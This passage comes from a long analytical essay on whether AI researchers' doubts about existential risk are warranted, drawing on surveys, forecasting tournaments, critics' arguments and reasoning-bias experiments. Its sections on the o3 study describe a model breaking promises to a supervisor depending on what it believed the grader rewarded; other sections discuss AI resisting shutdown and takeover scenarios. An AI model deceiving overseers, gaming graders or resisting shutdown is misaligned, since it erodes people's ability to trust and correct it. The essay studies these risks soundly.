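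The research group AI Impacts instead asked researchers to estimate the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the group's latest published survey, which 2,778 researchers took in October 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%.

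Someone can easily give both answers, because O'Donovan and colleagues asked which worry came first, while AI Impacts asked how likely one particular disaster was. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction but is certain that criminals will misuse AI could reasonably name misuse while still taking extinction seriously. So the 3.4% is not an estimate of how many researchers take existential risk seriously, and O'Donovan and colleagues infer a good deal from it when they call it a corrective to the focus on such risks.

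Asking for a probability has the opposite weakness, because people with no settled opinion may still give a number. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. AI Impacts uses this to argue that the result did not come from worried people being more likely to respond, and it is good evidence of that. It also suggests that many of the 5% answers were first guesses.

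The numbers are rough. AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI advances causing the disaster, but 10% when it was about the disaster happening because humans could not control AI. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause the disaster. In another study that AI Impacts cites, one group gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than usual after the researchers mentioned some unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that only one study has found an effect that large, and that it is hard to see why someone who means one in a million would write 5%.

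Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% to almost the same question among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitation, and 15% of those it contacted took part. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from about 4% of the people they emailed.

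Some researchers object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the AI Impacts survey questions and declined to answer. Some questions asked him to assume that someone will build a machine better than humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey invited guesses about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

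Van Erven's complaint is fair, and Conitzer, who is worried about the risk, sees the same problem. He describes a meeting in October 2026 where a group tried to list the conditions under which AI systems could safely design their own successors. The suggestions ranged from better computer security to making sure the AI did not fill the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members were imagining quite different futures, and that people do not yet know how to think clearly about the question. Van Erven treats this vagueness as a reason to attend to other problems, while Conitzer wants it cleared up before anyone goes ahead.

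He also offers a reason why academics so often decline to argue about the future. AI researchers had twice promised far more than they could deliver, and they learned to value rigorous results over prediction after losing funding and reputation in the "AI winters". A researcher trained in that tradition may say the extinction argument is wrong when she means it is not the kind of argument she accepts. That doubt about method gives her no particular reason to think the conclusion is false.

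The typical answer in the AI Impacts survey, a 5% chance of extinction, also makes it hard to sort researchers into doubters and believers. Someone who gives that answer rejects the conclusion that extinction will happen, but 5% is still a high risk, since hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

Researchers may well be more worried today. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Neither source shows how likely these people think extinction is, and someone can want a slower pace for other reasons.

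### Did weeks of argument close the gap?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether doubters and worriers would come to agree if they heard each other out, and it reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people concerned about AI, all of them specialists in the subject, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over about eight weeks, each participant spent dozens of hours reading, debating and making forecasts. The institute called this an adversarial collaboration, because opponents worked together to find out what they disagreed about.

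At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither had moved much. The institute had also asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the groups expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between them by only about one point.

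Several simple explanations for the gap had little support. The institute found some evidence that the participants had engaged seriously and understood one another. The two groups did not differ greatly about the next few years, and both thought AI would probably outperform humans at intellectual work by the end of the century.

They disagreed more about what would happen after that, and about how to reason. The sceptics thought that predicting the end of humanity was an extraordinary claim that needed correspondingly strong evidence, and they expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than humans was so unusual that past technologies were a poor guide. Views like these affect a person's opinion of many things besides AI, and no event before 2030 is likely to overturn them.

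Part of the gap came from the time frame and the definition of disaster. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Someone who heard only the 0.12% figure would not have known that the two groups were this close on the broader question.

The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common such differences are. Most of the sceptics were also forecasters, not AI researchers. But the project does show that a person can study the case for AI risk for weeks, with its defenders available to answer questions, and still reject it. The concerned participants also heard the sceptics out and stayed worried. Keeping either view is therefore poor evidence that a person never considered the other side.

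### Critics who say which step they reject

Some critics have set out their objections in enough detail for others to answer them.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass humans. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and that performance usually grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. If every doubling of computing power adds the same fixed amount of ability, then even exponential growth in computing power gives only steady progress. Bottlenecks also limit the speed of research. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly but the remaining tenth still takes people as long as before, research goes only ten times faster, however clever the AI becomes.

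This is a real argument with premises that evidence can test. In one small test, Conitzer asked a commercial AI system, with almost no instructions, to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. It did both without help, though the model was poor, partly because the system had little computing power. The result suggests that AI can already carry out many of the steps in building AI. That weakens the case for one possible bottleneck but does not address Thorstad's point about diminishing returns. Thorstad's paper is also a weaker objection to Carlsmith than to some other writers, since Carlsmith puts little weight on sudden self-improvement. Thorstad has criticised Carlsmith separately, arguing that he gives too little reason to expect AI systems to seek power on the scale needed to disempower humanity.

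Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to that same step on technical grounds. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals want to survive and dominate because evolution selected them for it, and that AI systems don't go through such selection, so intelligence alone would not give them that drive.

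Russell answered that an AI system needs no survival instinct. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that designers could add safeguards to the robot's objective and would be foolish not to. The disagreement had narrowed from whether machines have instincts to whether adequate safeguards are easy to build, which is the question Carlsmith's third premise addresses. It could narrow only because LeCun had given his reason. Evidence since then has not favoured the view that such safeguards are easy to build. Conitzer mentions several new kinds of safety failure in leading models over the past two years, including hacking incidents, and is not sure that anyone clearly foresaw them.

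Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much more of the case for concern. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They do not assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks. Above all, they argue that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI affects the world.

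Their argument bears most directly on Carlsmith's fifth premise, that a loss of control would grow until nearly everyone had lost power. Institutions that hand over authority slowly have time to notice trouble and take that authority back. But they may hand over more than they realise. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who has the final say on bail but sees that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. Experienced judges already tend to defer to such simple systems, and people may find it harder still to overrule a system that argues better than they do.

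### Can a silent doubter borrow these reasons?

A researcher who has never explained her doubts might say that she agrees with Thorstad, or LeCun, or Kapoor and his colleagues. Sometimes this is fair, since everyone relies on other people's arguments and she may recognise in one of theirs what had been bothering her for years. But she may also be adopting a respectable reason for a choice she made on other grounds, as the shoppers did with the stockings. One way to tell is to ask what she would think if the reason failed. If she learned that good safeguards were extremely hard to build and remained just as sure that AI is safe, then LeCun's argument had not been the reason for her confidence.

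A doubter who borrows a critic's reason also can't use it to support a stronger conclusion than the critic did. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks, so citing them doesn't support the view that there is nothing to defend against. Some of the critics' reasons also conflict. LeCun thinks that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, while Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep growing fast. A doubter who cites both has to say which forecast she accepts.

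She also needs a reason for choosing these experts. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, think AI could endanger civilisation. If she has compared their arguments with LeCun's and finds his better, she has a view of her own and can probably explain it. But his expertise adds nothing to her case if she chose him because she already liked his conclusion.

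## Does working on AI train the judgment that the doubt relies on?

A doubter who doesn't want to rely on other people's reasons can cite her own years of building AI systems. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, those years could have trained her intuition only on questions with reliable cues and quick, clear feedback. Carlsmith's argument requires at least five kinds of judgment, and researchers get plenty of feedback on some and none on others.

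| Judgment | Carlsmith's premises | When researchers find out | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this training run work? | 1 | Hours to weeks | Very clear |
| What will models be able to do in a year? | 1 | A year | Clear on tests, less clear on real work |
| Does training produce the goals the designers intended? | 3 and 4 | Days for behaviour, perhaps never for goals | Often misleading |
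| How will companies, governments and the public respond? | 2 and 5 | Years | Murky, with few cases |
| Does a catastrophe follow? | 4 and 5 | Only if it happens | No cases |

An experienced researcher may have seen the results of hundreds of training runs, but no one has seen AI systems take control from humanity, or seen humanity keep control of systems that could easily have taken it. (The sixth premise is a question of values, so no result could settle it.) There is some record of how well people make judgments that fall between predicting the result of a training run and predicting a takeover.

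### Forecasting next year's models

Between 2021 and 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

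One would expect this if working in the field and then seeing the answers trains a person's judgment. But two years allow only one round of correction, and the researchers may have learned only to guess higher.

A later survey asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and most were alarmed. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

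| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
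| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, apart from Cybench. They did worse on how the world would react, predicting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. This looks like fractionated expertise, though two questions about society are very little evidence. The results also don't show that being alarmed improves forecasting, because no comparable group of calm people answered the same questions.

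### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Before the Forecasting Research Institute ran the eight-week debate between doubters and worriers, it held a similar but much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The experts specialised in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general, and about 30 of them counted as AI experts.

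Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, the superforecasters and experts met and tried to persuade each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the institute offered prizes for giving good reasons in writing.

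The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The AI figures come from an account by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar and include only the AI experts' estimates. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and include estimates from experts in every field.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
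| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

Four months of discussion changed hardly anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little risk of being embarrassed by events, than if they were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. As evidence, they report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

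Their first piece of evidence is not very strong, because someone who believes the danger will come from systems much more capable than those of 2022 should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain away. If freedom from embarrassment explains why the worried group did not change its view, it can explain the superforecasters' stubbornness equally well.

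Some participants had more mundane explanations. In comments on the announcement, one doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex questions. Another said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then.

The experts' higher estimates may also partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% does not measure what people learn from working on AI.

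The superforecasters and the AI experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, rather than about whether it would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and on this assumption it was still six times as high. In the disagreement about how people would respond, for example, some teams argued that nobody would give AI control of critical systems because of the danger, while others argued that people would do so because it was so much more efficient.

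### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay its forecasters, so for questions beyond 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Participants who predicted best tended to be less worried. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole.

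That top fifth was five people. The superforecasters also scored better because they were good at predicting one another's answers, and they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, so their scores may reflect familiarity with that community more than skill at forecasting.

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) described this as a field where feedback is slow and substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring has not yet solved that problem.

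### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

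Both groups underestimated AI, the experts less so. This modestly supports the idea that knowing a field helps. The four surprises probably had the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Both groups also expected much more progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air than has happened, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

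Over all 38 questions, the experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Taken individually, neither group's forecasters beat the two simple rules of predicting no change and predicting that existing trends would continue.

The institute also found that forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Neither calm superforecasters nor alarmed experts can therefore cite the tournament as evidence for their view. But the accuracy score combines forecasts about AI, such as whether it would win Olympiad medals, with forecasts about other things, such as hydrogen prices. It could therefore miss a link between foreseeing AI progress and worrying about it.

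The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The answer will be useful feedback on Carlsmith's first premise, but it won't show who was right about the fifth.

### Do AI specialists forecast differently from economists?

In June 2025 the institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. If working on AI trained people to foresee its effects, the computer scientists should have forecast differently from the economists.

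*Introducing LEAP* found few differences between the forecasts of different kinds of expert. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individuals disagreed a great deal, but their professions explained little of the disagreement. Most of these forecasts are not yet due, so nobody knows how accurate they are. But if two groups give nearly the same median answers, one group's median cannot turn out much more accurate than the other's.

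Panel members do respond to events. In spring 2026 the panel revisited a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had raised their estimates, the superforecasters by more. The typical expert now gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AI could outdo 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job at a reasonable cost. If that happened, the typical expert's best guess for the date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

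The same survey shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

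Next, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. A person's estimate of catastrophe can therefore depend heavily on her forecast of what AI will be able to do, and she does get feedback on that forecast. If a doubter is calm because she expects slow progress, but she has underestimated progress several times, she has a reason to worry more even without feedback on catastrophe itself.

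Feedback about institutions is harder to interpret. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who had predicted swift government action and someone who had predicted that governments would step in only after release would both feel vindicated.

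### When good behaviour teaches the wrong lesson

Researchers see how a model behaves every day, but this gives them limited feedback on whether training gave it the goals they intended, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. During training, an automatic grader scores the model's answers. A model whose goal is to do what its developers want and a model whose goal is to get high scores will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

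In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that a grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and counted how often each copy broke it.

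They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. A researcher who had only watched it keep its promises when the grader wanted honesty would have drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate observations. She would have been like Hogarth's physician, whose ward rounds kept seeming to confirm a mistaken belief.

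This is evidence for Carlsmith's third premise that ordinary training for ability can produce a model that looks good and pursues something its developers did not intend. It doesn't show that the released version of o3 behaves this way, since the tested versions had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues argue that standard safety training may not be enough to remove the problem, but they did not test that here. Breaking a promise to finish a coding task is also not the same as seeking power. A doubter can accept all of these results and still reject premises 4 and 5.

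### Experience with older systems

The o3 results also show how quickly experience can go out of date. Someone who formed her impression of the model from the early version would have thought the grader's wishes made little difference to it, and she would have been badly wrong about the late version from the same training run.

Over a career the change is far greater. A researcher with twenty years' experience probably spent most of them on systems that labelled a picture or completed a sentence and then stopped. She learned, correctly, that such systems do nothing between requests and that a mistake in one output does not affect the next. Today's leading models can work as agents for hours or days, choosing their own steps and using other software. An early mistake can affect everything an agent does afterwards, and the agent may face situations that nobody tested.

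Much of her knowledge will carry over, such as how training data shapes a model or why a run becomes unstable, but her sense of what a model would never do is less likely to. Like the fire commander in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, she may see familiar signs in a structure that no longer behaves as it used to. Twenty years of work on AI would then be a weaker credential than it sounds, and the last two years may matter more than the first eighteen.

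Alarmed experts can have outdated intuitions too. Some formed their picture of dangerous AI before language models existed, by imagining a machine that pursued one fixed goal with perfect consistency. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing may go wrong in quite different ways, or be easier to guide in some respects. Alarmed experts also have to ask which of their expectations came from systems like those in use today.

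### Alarm without feedback

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and no human could stop them. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the next year alone. For the three-year risk to reach 50%, the risk in each of the other two years would have to be about 25%.

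Christiano knows far more than most people about how training works and has had plenty of feedback on it, but he has had no feedback on takeovers. He told his audience that the field has seen roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. A neonatal nurse might say something similar about a baby, but the nurse has watched other babies fall ill. Nobody has watched an AI takeover, so Christiano must have worked out the warning signs by reasoning about what one would look like. His warning therefore depends entirely on that reasoning, and his sense of recognition gives it no further support.

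He does give reasons, in an argument spread over three evenings. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that his message was about the alignment problem and how quickly time to solve it is running out. The o3 results are some evidence that the problem is real. People can examine the steps from there to a takeover within three years, as they can Thorstad's or LeCun's reasons for doubt. If an equally distinguished researcher said only that she had a terrible feeling about the next three years, her feeling would deserve no more trust than a colleague's unexplained calm.

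Both sides will learn less from the next few years than they might expect. Someone who puts the risk of a takeover by November 2027 at 10% expects a 90% chance of no takeover, while someone who puts the risk near zero expects a chance of nearly 100%. A year without a takeover would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the calm view by only about 1.1. Three such years would double the odds if development had continued at full speed, and would mean less if governments had slowed it down. If a takeover did happen, the evidence would come too late to be much use.

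Calm experts are especially prone to mistake years without a catastrophe for a good record. A researcher who has expected no catastrophe every year for twenty years has been right twenty times, but that is little evidence against people who worry about AI, because for most of that time they expected the same. Even the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI by 2030 only a 0.02% chance.

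### Can researchers at least recognise hype?

A doubter might accept all this and still argue that AI researchers learn to recognize exaggerated claims about AI. They read such claims constantly, and they often find out within months that a method did not work or a demonstration was misleading. Perhaps the argument for AI risk seems wrong to them because it resembles those claims.

There is some evidence that experts are right to discount bold predictions. *Introducing LEAP* compares the panel's forecasts with those of AI company leaders, including Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In spring 2026 the panel's median forecast for when AI could do nearly all professional desk work was still 2050, so it is unlikely that many members thought Musk's prediction had come true.

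But someone who rejects every dramatic claim about AI would also have been right about Musk, without being able to tell accurate claims from exaggerated ones. The tournament's experts also thought the Olympiad gold medal unlikely. A fair test would mix exaggerated claims about AI with accurate ones, collect researchers' quick verdicts, and check them a few months later.

LEAP provides a small example of the skill. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader noticed that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panel members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. The two differ in the same way that predicting a candidate will get 55% of the vote differs from giving her a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP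 survey*, and the institute corrected its report.

These critics could say exactly what was wrong, which is typical of the skill. An inflated claim about AI usually has an identifiable fault, such as test questions that leaked into the training data or a demonstration chosen from many failed attempts. Someone good at spotting such faults may sense a problem before she can name it, but she can normally find the cause once she looks. If a researcher's doubts about Carlsmith's argument come from this skill, she should be able to say which of his premises is inflated.

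## How can warranted doubt be told from refusal or inability to engage?

A researcher who can't say which premise of an argument is inflated may still have a trained sense that one of them is, or she may just dislike the conclusion. The many psychology experiments on how people treat arguments and evidence they dislike suggest ways to tell which.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic short arguments and told them to assume that everything they read was true and decide only whether the conclusion followed. In one argument, no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. The conclusion is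 hard to believe, but it follows. If "cigarettes" and "addictive things" change places only in the premises, the conclusion no longer follows.

The table shows the percentage of students who said that the conclusion followed.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
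| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted a believable conclusion equally often whether or not it followed. They accepted unbelievable conclusions much less often, but logic still affected their answers, since 46% accepted one that followed and only 8% accepted one that didn't. The effect still appears in *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, where people answered such questions correctly 99% of the time when belief agreed with logic and 55% when the two conflicted.

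It is reasonable to doubt that some cigarettes are not addictive, but the students were wrong to say that the conclusion did not follow from the premises. A sceptic who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely makes the same mistake only if she uses that opinion to judge whether the argument's steps are sound.

In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and concluded that an unbelievable conclusion makes people less willing to call an argument valid, but does not in general make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. So a researcher who finds human extinction outlandish will probably object too readily to any argument for it, but may still be able to tell a good version from a bad one.

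Evans and his colleagues also asked students to explain their answers. In the second experiment, 48 students did this for a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Of the 29 who correctly accepted it, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Fourteen of those 19 brought up something irrelevant. Failing to mention the premises is only limited evidence that a doubter is biased, however, because the pattern was weaker in the other experiments and Evans and colleagues suspect that some of the explanations were rationalisations.

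In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, nine accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. The students therefore didn't divide neatly into logical and biased people, and someone's reaction to a single argument is weak evidence of how she reacts to arguments in general.

### Harder questions for unwelcome evidence

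In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 Stanford students two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Guess and Coppock (2020) compared the results with those of their own replication, which they ran online in 2014 with 118 people. Participants rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8.

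| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that it deters | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Both groups had a higher opinion of the study that agreed with them. The usual explanation is that people take arguments they agree with at face value and scrutinise those they disagree with (Edwards and Smith, 1996).

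The original experiment is better known for finding that both groups said the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme. Guess and Coppock got the same result when they analysed their data in the same way, but they point out that the original experiment had no control group. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise found that mixed evidence only occasionally drives people further apart. A researcher may therefore complain that an argument is feeble while it is changing her mind, so it is better to ask for her probability estimate before and after she reads it than to ask what she thinks of it.

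People also take longer to accept bad news. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes a 1992 study in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited for it to change colour. Some believed that a change meant they were ill, others that it meant they were well. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People who believed that no change meant they were ill waited longer before accepting the result.

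Experts do this too. Science News' *Journal bias* reports an experiment in which Seth Leopold's team sent a paper on orthopaedic surgery to more than 200 trained reviewers. Some got a version in which the treatment made a difference, and the others got one in which it made none. The methods were word-for-word identical, and the team had planted five subtle errors in each version. Reviewers of the positive version rated the methods more highly and found fewer errors, an average of 0.41 against 0.85. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes a later experiment by Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz, which found a milder preference, about one point out of ten, among 127 conference reviewers. But those reviewers saw only a 300-word abstract and had no planted errors to find.

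Leopold's reviewers found twice as many real errors in the paper they liked less, so a sceptic who dislikes the conclusion of an AI risk argument is probably better at finding its flaws than a believer of equal ability. If she has searched hard and still found none, that is stronger evidence for the argument than the same result from the believer would be.

### Goldman's advice on choosing between experts

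Most people who hear a researcher dismiss an argument cannot settle the matter by studying it themselves, because experts have, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* puts it, a "significant edge" from their training. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what else they can go on. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over a rival:

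1. the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
2. whether other experts agree with her
3. what people qualified to judge experts think of her, including her degrees and other credentials
4. her interests and biases
5. her track record

A novice usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly. If one expert rebuts everything her rival says and the rival never rebuts her, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably take this as a sign that she knows more, even without being able to tell whether her rebuttals are correct. He calls this evidence indirect and inconclusive. Quick, fluent answers are a much weaker sign, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

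Indirect evidence of this kind is especially unfair to someone whose knowledge is tacit. People who work full time on AI risk have heard the common objections and have answers ready, while an engineer may be hearing the argument for the first time. Similarly, a student who had just studied the textbook might have out-argued the neonatal nurses who couldn't explain how they knew a baby was ill.

Counting how many experts agree also has problems. Goldman argues that a second expert adds nothing if she would have agreed with the first whether he was right or wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not true in general. Goldman's other sources of evidence are more useful for judging an expert who doubts a claim without giving reasons, because they don't depend on her ability to argue.

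### Does she know what she is rejecting?

A first test is to ask the expert to restate the argument until someone who believes it agrees that she has it right. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version on Econlib (2011), which he called the ideological Turing test. In the procedure quoted in Multicore's *Ideological Turing Tests*, Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room. Liberal readers would question them all for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal.

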